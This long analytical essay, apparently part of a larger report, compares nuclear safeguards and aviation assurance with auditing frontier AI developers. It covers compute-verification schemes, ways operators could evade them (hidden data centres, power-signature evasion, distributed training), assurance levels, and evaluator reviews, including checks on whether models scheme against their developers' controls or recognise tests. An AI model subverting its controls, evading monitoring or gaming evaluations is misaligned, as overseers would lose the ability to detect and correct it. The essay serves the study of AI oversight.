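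| Verification level | Chance of selecting a falsified item | Containers to check out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 11 |
| Medium | 50% | 32 |
| High | 90% | 88 |

The formula is a good approximation. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* reports that the exact sample size is never more than three items smaller in the cases that matter to inspectors. In this example, the exact size is 87.

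The sample stays small because a bomb needs plutonium from several containers. If a single container held enough, r would be 1 and the inspectors would have to check 180 of the 200. An auditor looking for one dangerous failure also has r = 1, and so would have to check a similar share of cases.

A state could also take a little from many containers. If it removed 1 kg from each of eight, a sample of 51 would probably include one of them, but the inspectors would need an instrument that could tell a half-full container from a full one. If it removed 100 g from each of 80, a sample of six would be enough, but the instrument would have to detect a 5% shortfall. The agency therefore divides its sample between quick, crude tests and slower, more precise ones.

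A sample can also include a falsified container that the instrument fails to identify. The agency separates the probability of selecting a falsified item from the probability of identifying it, much as auditors separate sampling risk from non-sampling risk. In the example, if the instrument identified an empty container only 80% of the time, the chance of detection would fall from 90% to about 83%.

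### Why the arithmetic works for plutonium

The formula depends on several facts about nuclear material. Inspectors can count containers and weigh what is in them. Moving plutonium does not create more of it, and it is lost only through processes that physicists and plant operators can measure. The amount a bomb needs is roughly known, which gives r a value.

Even so, this approach works better for sealed containers than for plants that process powders and liquids. Operators there compare the amount that should be present with the amount they measure, and call the difference "material unaccounted for". A state could hide a theft inside the measurement error, and checking more containers would not help. For illustration, suppose the error in the balance has a standard deviation of 2 kg. If inspectors keep false alarms to 1%, the level the agency gives as typical, they would notice a loss of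 8 kg about 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 4 kg, they would notice it only about 37% of the time.

Sampling also covers only what a state has declared. In the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities were discovered in some states, the agency began to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. It drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access. The agency draws its "broader conclusion", that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, only for states that have accepted the protocol. It calls its assurance credible and says absolute assurance is not possible.

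### What in AI resembles plutonium

Researchers who want to verify rules on AI often start from the nuclear precedent. They have three main candidates for something to count, and each lacks at least one of plutonium's useful properties:

| Item | Can inspectors count it? | Does the total stay the same? | Is a dangerous amount known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes | Nearly | Yes, about 8 kg |
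| AI chips | Yes, by serial number | Nearly, as nobody can copy a chip | No, and it falls as training methods improve |
| Training runs | Only if someone declares or records them | No, a run ends and may leave no trace | Laws use limits on computation, but these do not measure danger |
| Copies of model weights | No | No, anyone with a copy can make another | Yes, one copy |

Chips are the closest match to nuclear material, so most proposals count chips and use them to find training runs. Model weights are the worst match. A state that steals 2 kg of plutonium still needs another 6 kg for a weapon, and the theft leaves the store 2 kg short. A thief who copies a model's weights has the complete model, and the developer's own copy is unchanged.

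### Sampling chips to find a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine. In its design, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, at random times. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the fingerprints. The operator must then provide a training transcript for each fingerprint, including the data and settings, and the inspectors check whether this training would have produced those weights. Governments would track chips from the factory so that operators could not hide any.

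Here, r corresponds to the number of chips that a forbidden run occupies. Suppose an operator owns 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. Such a run would occupy about 3,800 chips for a month. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips, or 3.6% of all the operator's chips, would hold evidence of the run. By the zero-failure formula, inspecting 63 chips a month, or 756 a year, would be enough. Shavit's figure is 771 a year.

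Assuming 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as powerful as an H100, one estimate is 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had active in 2021. Smaller training runs are much harder to catch. Finding every run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model, among 10 million H100s would take about 2.4 million inspections a year.

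Shavit's 90% is the chance that inspectors select an incriminating chip. Shavit assumes that they will then recognise the evidence, but this depends on checking the transcripts, and researchers have already fooled earlier methods of doing so. Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem. His calculation also covers only runs that reach twice the limit, because a fingerprint saved before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors could compensate by searching for runs that exceed half the limit.

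### Later proposals

Some later work replaces inspections with continuous measurement. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe accounting similar to the nuclear material balance. Sensors such as power meters would estimate how much computation a data centre performed, and inspectors would check that the declared work adds up to that total, without needing fingerprints from the chips. This is one of six largely independent layers they propose. The others are security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They expect the technical layers to be open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

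*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests how often a power meter outside the chips can detect hidden training in a data centre whose operator claims to run only finished models. The test looks for the regular rhythm of training and catches most hidden runs within a day. The strongest evasion found escaped for a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more computation to produce an equally good model. That miss rate is close to the 10% that the IAEA accepts at its highest level. Like detection rates measured with planted flaws, it applies only to the evasions that the researchers thought of.

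*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design in which taps on every cable would record fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it. This would make it harder to smuggle out the results of a secret run, including weights, through those cables. A demonstration device still has to be developed, and the design cannot recover a copy that has already left.

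Physical inspection needs the least new technology, but it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checking the serial numbers of a random sample of exported chips, but warns of forgery, citing the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Inspectors should therefore test that the equipment works and look for altered labels. They also need a reliable record of which chips should be there, since serial numbers prove little without one.

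### What chip inspections leave out

The largest gap is undeclared hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they give more attention to monitoring known data centres than to finding hidden ones. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which had located only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch AI's count targeted large sites, and a chip it did not locate is not necessarily hidden. But the paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

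Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. By Shavit's figures, a site of that size running at full efficiency could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in about 12 days, and one of 10^26, the threshold for California's law, in about four months. As training becomes more efficient, the same site could produce a more capable model, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to become intractable before the other parts of verification do.

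Violators could also combine hidden and monitored chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a developer that does forbidden research in a small secret data centre, then does the final training in a large declared one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that distributed training, which joins many small sites into one run, may make it hard to exempt even data centres with a few hundred chips. Shavit's scheme also doesn't cover consumer chips or older chips that lack the necessary security features.

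Timing is another weakness. Shavit's example allows inspectors up to 30 days after a run ends, similar to the IAEA's one-month goal. A finished model needs no conversion into metal parts, and someone could copy its weights long before the inspectors arrive. Shavit notes that inspectors could catch a run before it is complete by setting a lower limit, but this would require more inspections.

Most importantly for a threshold claim, none of these methods measures what a model can do. Two training runs of the same size may produce models with very different abilities, and a small amount of further training can add a dangerous skill. Baker and colleagues say that checking whether a developer followed a technical rule is separate from checking whether the rule reduces the risk. The IAEA's work is divided in the same way, but the amount of plutonium that is dangerous can be estimated fairly well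 from physics.

Chip accounting could still help an auditor test whether a developer's disclosures are complete. If the declared training, testing and customer use account for only 80% of the computation in a developer's data centres, the rest might have been used for a more capable model that the developer never mentioned. An auditor of a single company could make this comparison from the company's records and power data, without an international treaty.

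### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators face a different kind of hazard, because an aircraft maker usually wants its product to be safe. For large passenger aircraft, any type of system failure that could cause a catastrophe must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a limit of about one in a billion per flight-hour.

Aviation's limit of one failure per billion flight-hours for each type of catastrophic system failure comes from dividing up an overall limit. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight-hours, with about a tenth of these due to aircraft systems, or one per 10 million flight-hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 types of potentially catastrophic system failure and allowed each a hundredth of the total. The assumption of 100 is arbitrary, and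 the approach works only if engineers can list the failures.

Engineers can use failure records to estimate how likely ordinary components are to fail, then multiply the probabilities for independent parts to estimate the chance that they all fail. That estimate is far too low if a shared cause, such as ice, disables two sensors together. Regulators therefore add a rule that does not depend on these calculations. Since 2024, the US aviation regulation has expressly stated that no single failure may cause a catastrophic one, so a manufacturer cannot comply by calculating that one part is extremely reliable.

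### Grading how software is built

Testing software for long enough to show one failure in a billion hours is impractical, as Butler and Finelli calculated, so aviation regulators accept evidence about how a company built it instead. Engineers first ask what would happen if the software went wrong, and the answer sets its design assurance level. The industry standard DO-178C then lists the objectives the company must meet:

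| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for that effect, per flight-hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 |
| D | Minor | More than 1 in 100,000 allowed | 26 |
| E | None | None | 0 |

The objectives include tracing each piece of code to a written requirement and testing it against that requirement. The higher levels differ mainly in rigour. At Level A, for example, if the code opens a valve only when pressure is high and the aircraft is on the ground, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Someone other than the author must also check the work for 30 of the 71 objectives, compared with 18 at Level B.

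Under the standard, meeting the objectives for a level does not give the software a failure rate, so nobody can put Level A software into the calculation as "one in a billion". In an auditor's terms, the regulator decides how serious an error would be and then relies almost entirely on controls over the work, without putting a number on the chance that an error remains.

### Known failures and long service

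The method depends on engineers knowing how an aircraft can fail and how bad each failure would be. Boeing misjudged this for the 737 MAX, whose software pushed the nose down on the signal of a single sensor. It assumed that pilots would quickly counteract a false signal, so it rated the failure as less than catastrophic, and the ban on single failures did not apply. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The software had done what its specification required, which is mainly what the assurance levels check.

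An AI developer would find it much harder to make the initial list. Engineers know that a wing can lose lift and an engine can stop, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose model could help an attacker. The analysis also assumes that parts fail by accident, whereas attackers would try to make two safeguards fail together.

Most of the objectives do not fit a neural network either. Developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line, so they cannot trace each weight to a requirement. The code that runs a model performs much the same operations for every request, so testers could run every line of it without learning how the model would answer a question about a virus.

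Level A software has flown for decades with very few catastrophic failures. This is strong evidence for the aviation method, but it does not prove the figure of one in a billion per flight-hour. To support that figure with 95% confidence, a type of system would need about 3 billion flight-hours without a failure, or 60 years at the earlier illustrative rate of 50 million hours a year. Frontier models have no comparable record, and developers replace them within months. Part of aviation's safety knowledge also came from investigating crashes. Regulators could ground the 737 MAX and require changes before it flew again, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been copied.

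## What an auditor could sign about catastrophic AI risk

When aviation regulators approve Level A software, they confirm that the company met the objectives for that level but do not assign the software a failure rate. An auditor of an AI developer also has to choose what to vouch for, and the options range from what the developer did, which is the easiest to sign, to what will happen to the public, which is the hardest.

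### Four opinions on one claim

Suppose, as an illustration, that under a developer's framework a model crosses the biological threshold if it scores 50% on a set of laboratory troubleshooting tasks, and that the developer keeps a margin of ten points. Its new model scored 31%. The developer released it with classifiers and claimed that it gives novices no significant help in making a biological weapon. An auditor could consider signing four different opinions about this release:

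| Opinion on | What the auditor would sign |
|---|---|
| The framework | The developer followed its published framework, in all material respects, when it tested and released the model |
| The controls | The biological classifiers and the rule for switching them off were well designed and worked from January to June |
| The evidence | The evidence supports the claim that the model, with its safeguards, stays below the threshold |
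| The remaining risk | The chance that the model contributes to a mass-casualty attack is below one in a million a year |

For the framework opinion, the auditor mainly needs a record of which model version staff tested, the result of every test, and the minutes of the release decision. Publishing a summary two days late would be immaterial. Testing an earlier version would be material if the released one might have scored above 40%. Narrowing the margin after seeing the result would also be material. The auditor can assess the inherent risk that staff skip a step and the control risk that nobody notices. Detection risk can be low because the auditor can examine every release and most steps leave a record, so reasonable assurance is realistic. The auditor should disclaim an opinion if the developer withholds the records or if the framework is too vague to test, for example if it requires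 an "appropriate" margin without giving a width. A clean framework opinion is weak evidence that the threshold claim is true, because a developer that set its threshold at 90% could follow its framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model.

The controls opinion covers only named controls, on named products, over a stated period. A material error would be a statement that the classifiers ran for every customer when they were switched off for one, or a deficiency that left only one control against a catastrophe. The auditor would need logs, staged failures and permission to attack the classifiers. Control risk is the subject of the opinion, and the auditor can estimate detection risk for the kinds of attack that testers already know, but not for new ones. The opinion leaves out inherent risk because it does not cover what the model can do without its safeguards. The auditor would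 need to disclaim an opinion on a control that had run for only a few days or had no logs.

Even an accurate controls opinion can mislead readers about what it covers. Brundage and colleagues describe "abstraction errors", in which an auditor treats one part of a company as if it represented the whole. A developer may have research versions of a model, or copies for particular customers, that are riskier than the public product. Staff may also change a filter setting or give the model a new tool after the audit. An opinion on a public chatbot does not necessarily cover any of these.

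For the evidence opinion, the auditor must judge whether the results justify the conclusion. This requires the unredacted report, a list of every evaluation including abandoned ones, access to the model without its safeguards, and time to repeat some tests and design others. Omitting a result of 47% would be a material error, and so would drawing a conclusion that does not follow from accurate results. The auditor can rate inherent risk in words and test the controls over reporting, but more tests cannot reduce detection risk below a certain level. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that the report presents the evidence fairly, but usually only limited assurance that the evidence is enough. If the result depends on an arbitrary choice, such as how to score a model that cheats, or the model may be recognising its tests, the auditor should disclaim an opinion.

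The remaining-risk opinion would require estimates of how many people might attempt an attack, how many would use this model, and how likely they are to succeed at each step. Nobody has the evidence to make these estimates. If the developer's estimate were one in a million and the truth one in 100,000, the error would be material, but no audit procedure could reveal it. Without outcomes to compare with the estimate, the auditor cannot assess any of the three risks in the audit risk model, and should disclaim an opinion on whatever number the developer gives.

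Financial auditors accept estimates of uncertain events, such as the cost of a lawsuit. They check the method, data and assumptions to judge whether the estimate is reasonable, not whether the company will win. An AI auditor could similarly conclude that a developer's risk estimate is reasonable, but that would be another opinion on the evidence and would not confirm the number.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

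METR has come closest to signing evidence opinions. In its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) followed up the arguments in Anthropic's drafts and obtained further non-public evidence, in writing and in conversation. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly in a later report.

The next review was less favourable. Anthropic had argued in a February 2026 report that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. An auditor of a threshold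 claim should look for the same mistake, because a test that nobody ran is easy to record as a pass. More broadly, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations suggested that the model could not do the work and there were no public reports of it automating any key field. The claim was therefore badly supported but probably true, and an auditor can express this only by judging the support and the truth separately. The absence of reports is reasonable evidence about a widely used model, but it would be poor evidence about biological weapons, since an attacker would not announce their progress.

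METR published two versions of its review, one of the report it first received and one that took into account changes Anthropic planned to make. It still found the conclusion inadequately supported in the updated version, and recommended that readers use the original. Publishing both lets readers see what a developer changed because of the review. METR stated its agreement in words and did not estimate the probability that it was wrong.

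### The four AI Assurance Levels

In the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose, access at each level adds to that at the level below.

| Level | Duration and access | Example conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; tests of the system from outside, with its classifiers on or off, and some internal information | Three weeks of tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
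| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months or longer; partial access to model internals, logs, decision records and staff in several departments | The auditors reproduced the developer's capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, any process or person | Records of computation confirm that there was no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, collusion among several parties, tampered hardware |
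| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Hardware records confirm that the developer kept to limits on dangerous training, even allowing for evasion | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of, unknown flaws in established cryptography |

At AAL-1 the auditors largely accept the developer's statements, and at AAL-2 they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. Audits at both levels may find errors but are less likely to find fraud. In the illustration, an AAL-2 team would probably notice that the developer had tested the wrong version of the model, but might not notice that an executive had hidden a score of 52%. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become achievable by mid-year with some investment. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. They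 estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

The assurance levels do not set an acceptable audit risk. Each higher level drops an assumption, such as that the developer is honest or that the sampled systems resemble the rest, so auditors can find some flaws that they could not have found at the level below. But nobody has measured how many flaws auditors still cannot find at each level. The risk of a wrong opinion also depends on how likely the claim is to be false, so a regulator who required AAL-2 for every model would get much more protection for some models than for others. Suppose, for illustration, that an AAL-2 audit misses 30% of false claims. If a weak model's claim has a 2% chance of being false, the risk that it is false and the audit misses it is 0.6%. If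 the claim for a model near the threshold has an 80% chance of being false, that risk is 24%.

Planting flaws for auditors to find at each level would show how often they detect them. Until someone does this, the wording of the levels is the best guide. Reasonable assurance seems closest to AAL-3, "high assurance", so an auditor working at AAL-2 should hesitate to claim reasonable assurance about a developer's risks as a whole. The claim is easier to justify for a narrow question, such as whether the developer followed its release procedure.

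Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to make "adverse inferences" when a developer refuses access without good reason, and cite ISA 705, the standard on modified audit opinions. If they mean an adverse opinion, they go further than the standard, because financial auditors do not give an adverse opinion for missing evidence alone. A regulator can be stricter and treat a refusal as a reason to investigate, as nuclear inspectors do.

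### What Illinois law and the White House accord require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, requires these developers to hire an auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The lead auditor signs a report that must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks, describe any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

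These duties correspond to the framework and controls opinions. The act requires developers to publish a framework that includes their thresholds and to comply with it, so the auditor in the illustration would check the test and the release decision against the 50% threshold and the ten-point margin. But the section the auditor must cover also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with wording and a good-faith exception like California's. Read literally, the act therefore requires the auditor to consider whether the threshold claim itself is materially false, which is much closer to an evidence opinion. Because of the exception, an auditor could find compliance even if the claim was wrong. An auditor in Illinois should state which question the opinion answers.

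The act does not define "material" or "substantially", or specify how confident the auditor must be. It requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" require reasonable assurance in financial audits, so an auditor might infer that level, but comparable standards for AI barely exist.

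Auditors in Illinois will see unredacted documents, although the developer may require them to read the documents on its premises and forbid them from taking notes. Their fee cannot depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with appropriate redactions. The copies sent to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency are also redacted.

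The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each company agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports. The wording covers how controls operate but not how they are designed. If a company never intended its classifier to catch requests in an obscure language, the classifier could operate as intended and miss all of them. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Its audit commitments also set no level of confidence.

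### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since begun to let outside researchers work inside their offices. Anthropic announced employee-like access for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026). The six-member team has company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute. These terms fit AAL-2 better than AAL-3, under which auditors could examine anything.

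The biological threshold claim is mainly the concern of another evaluator, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, so it investigates narrow questions and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It published a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights. For now, if no review of the August chapter appeared, readers could not tell whether SecureBio had found nothing or Anthropic had withheld approval.

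OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models behave and how they work inside; and METR. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will assess four claims:

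- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls
- strong tests do not bring out subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

These are suitable subjects for evidence opinions, though the third is especially difficult because a model that subverted its controls might leave no trace. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so none of the four is due to check whether a released model helps novices make biological weapons.

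Apollo's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include a useful substitute for a disclaimer. Apollo will report the questions it could not assess. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

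Critics say the access falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule makes fraud harder to find, because an employee who knew about a hidden test result would have good reason to stay silent. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

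None of these arrangements specifies how often the evaluators may be wrong.

### When readers mistake process for safety

With any such audit, people may mistake a clean opinion on process for an opinion that the model is safe. In a post quoted by The Western Journal, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the accord's controls and audits should make people more confident that each company's AI will do what it is meant to. But the accord only requires outside auditors to assess the controls.

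A process opinion can add little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have crossed a threshold. Developers that follow their frameworks detect 70% of the crossings, developers that skip steps detect none, and no test wrongly flags a model that has not crossed. A perfect auditor gives a clean framework opinion to every developer that followed its framework and to no others.

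| Models whose developers followed the framework | False threshold claims without an audit | False threshold claims with a clean framework opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14.0% | 7.0% |
| 90% | 8.5% | 7.0% |

If half the developers skip steps, a clean opinion halves the chance that a claim is false, but if nearly all of them comply, it barely changes that chance. In both cases, 7% of the claims are still false after a flawless audit, because the remaining errors come from the tests that the framework prescribes. A clean opinion could do harm if it makes people less careful. With 90% compliance, the audit's benefit disappears if readers who trust the opinion expose themselves to about 21% more risk, for example by relaxing other safeguards. With 50% compliance, they would have to double their exposure to cancel the benefit.

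The small size of the audit teams is another concern. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, and that whatever they have no time to reach goes unreviewed. He still preferred METR's access to none. After the July attack on Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They handed much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered significantly less reliable than people.

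The case for partial assurance is that without it, readers usually have only the developer's word. METR found the gaps in Anthropic's survey only because an outsider examined it, and the three researchers at OpenAI produced much of what the public knows about how the agents behaved. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields, but say it still provides meaningful evidence compared with self-assessment. If auditors refused to sign anything until they could vouch for the remaining risk, skipped tests and broken classifiers would go undiscovered in the meantime. This argument outweighs the worry about partial assurance, provided that readers can see what the auditor did not cover.

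The best protection is to put the clean opinions and the disclaimers in the same document. In the illustration, the auditor could sign the framework and controls opinions, give limited assurance on the evidence, and disclaim any opinion on the remaining risk. EY similarly declined to give assurance on Google's algorithms, but it said so deep in a long report. An AI auditor should put the disclaimer on the first page and title the document by its subject, such as "opinion on compliance with the framework", instead of "safety audit".

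Developers can still undo this when they publicise the result. In Illinois, the developer publishes a "high-level summary" of the audit alongside the redacted report, and most people will probably read only the summary. The act's ban on materially misleading statements could apply to a summary that left out the disclaimer, but the auditor could prevent this more directly by accepting the audit only if the developer agrees to quote all four conclusions together.
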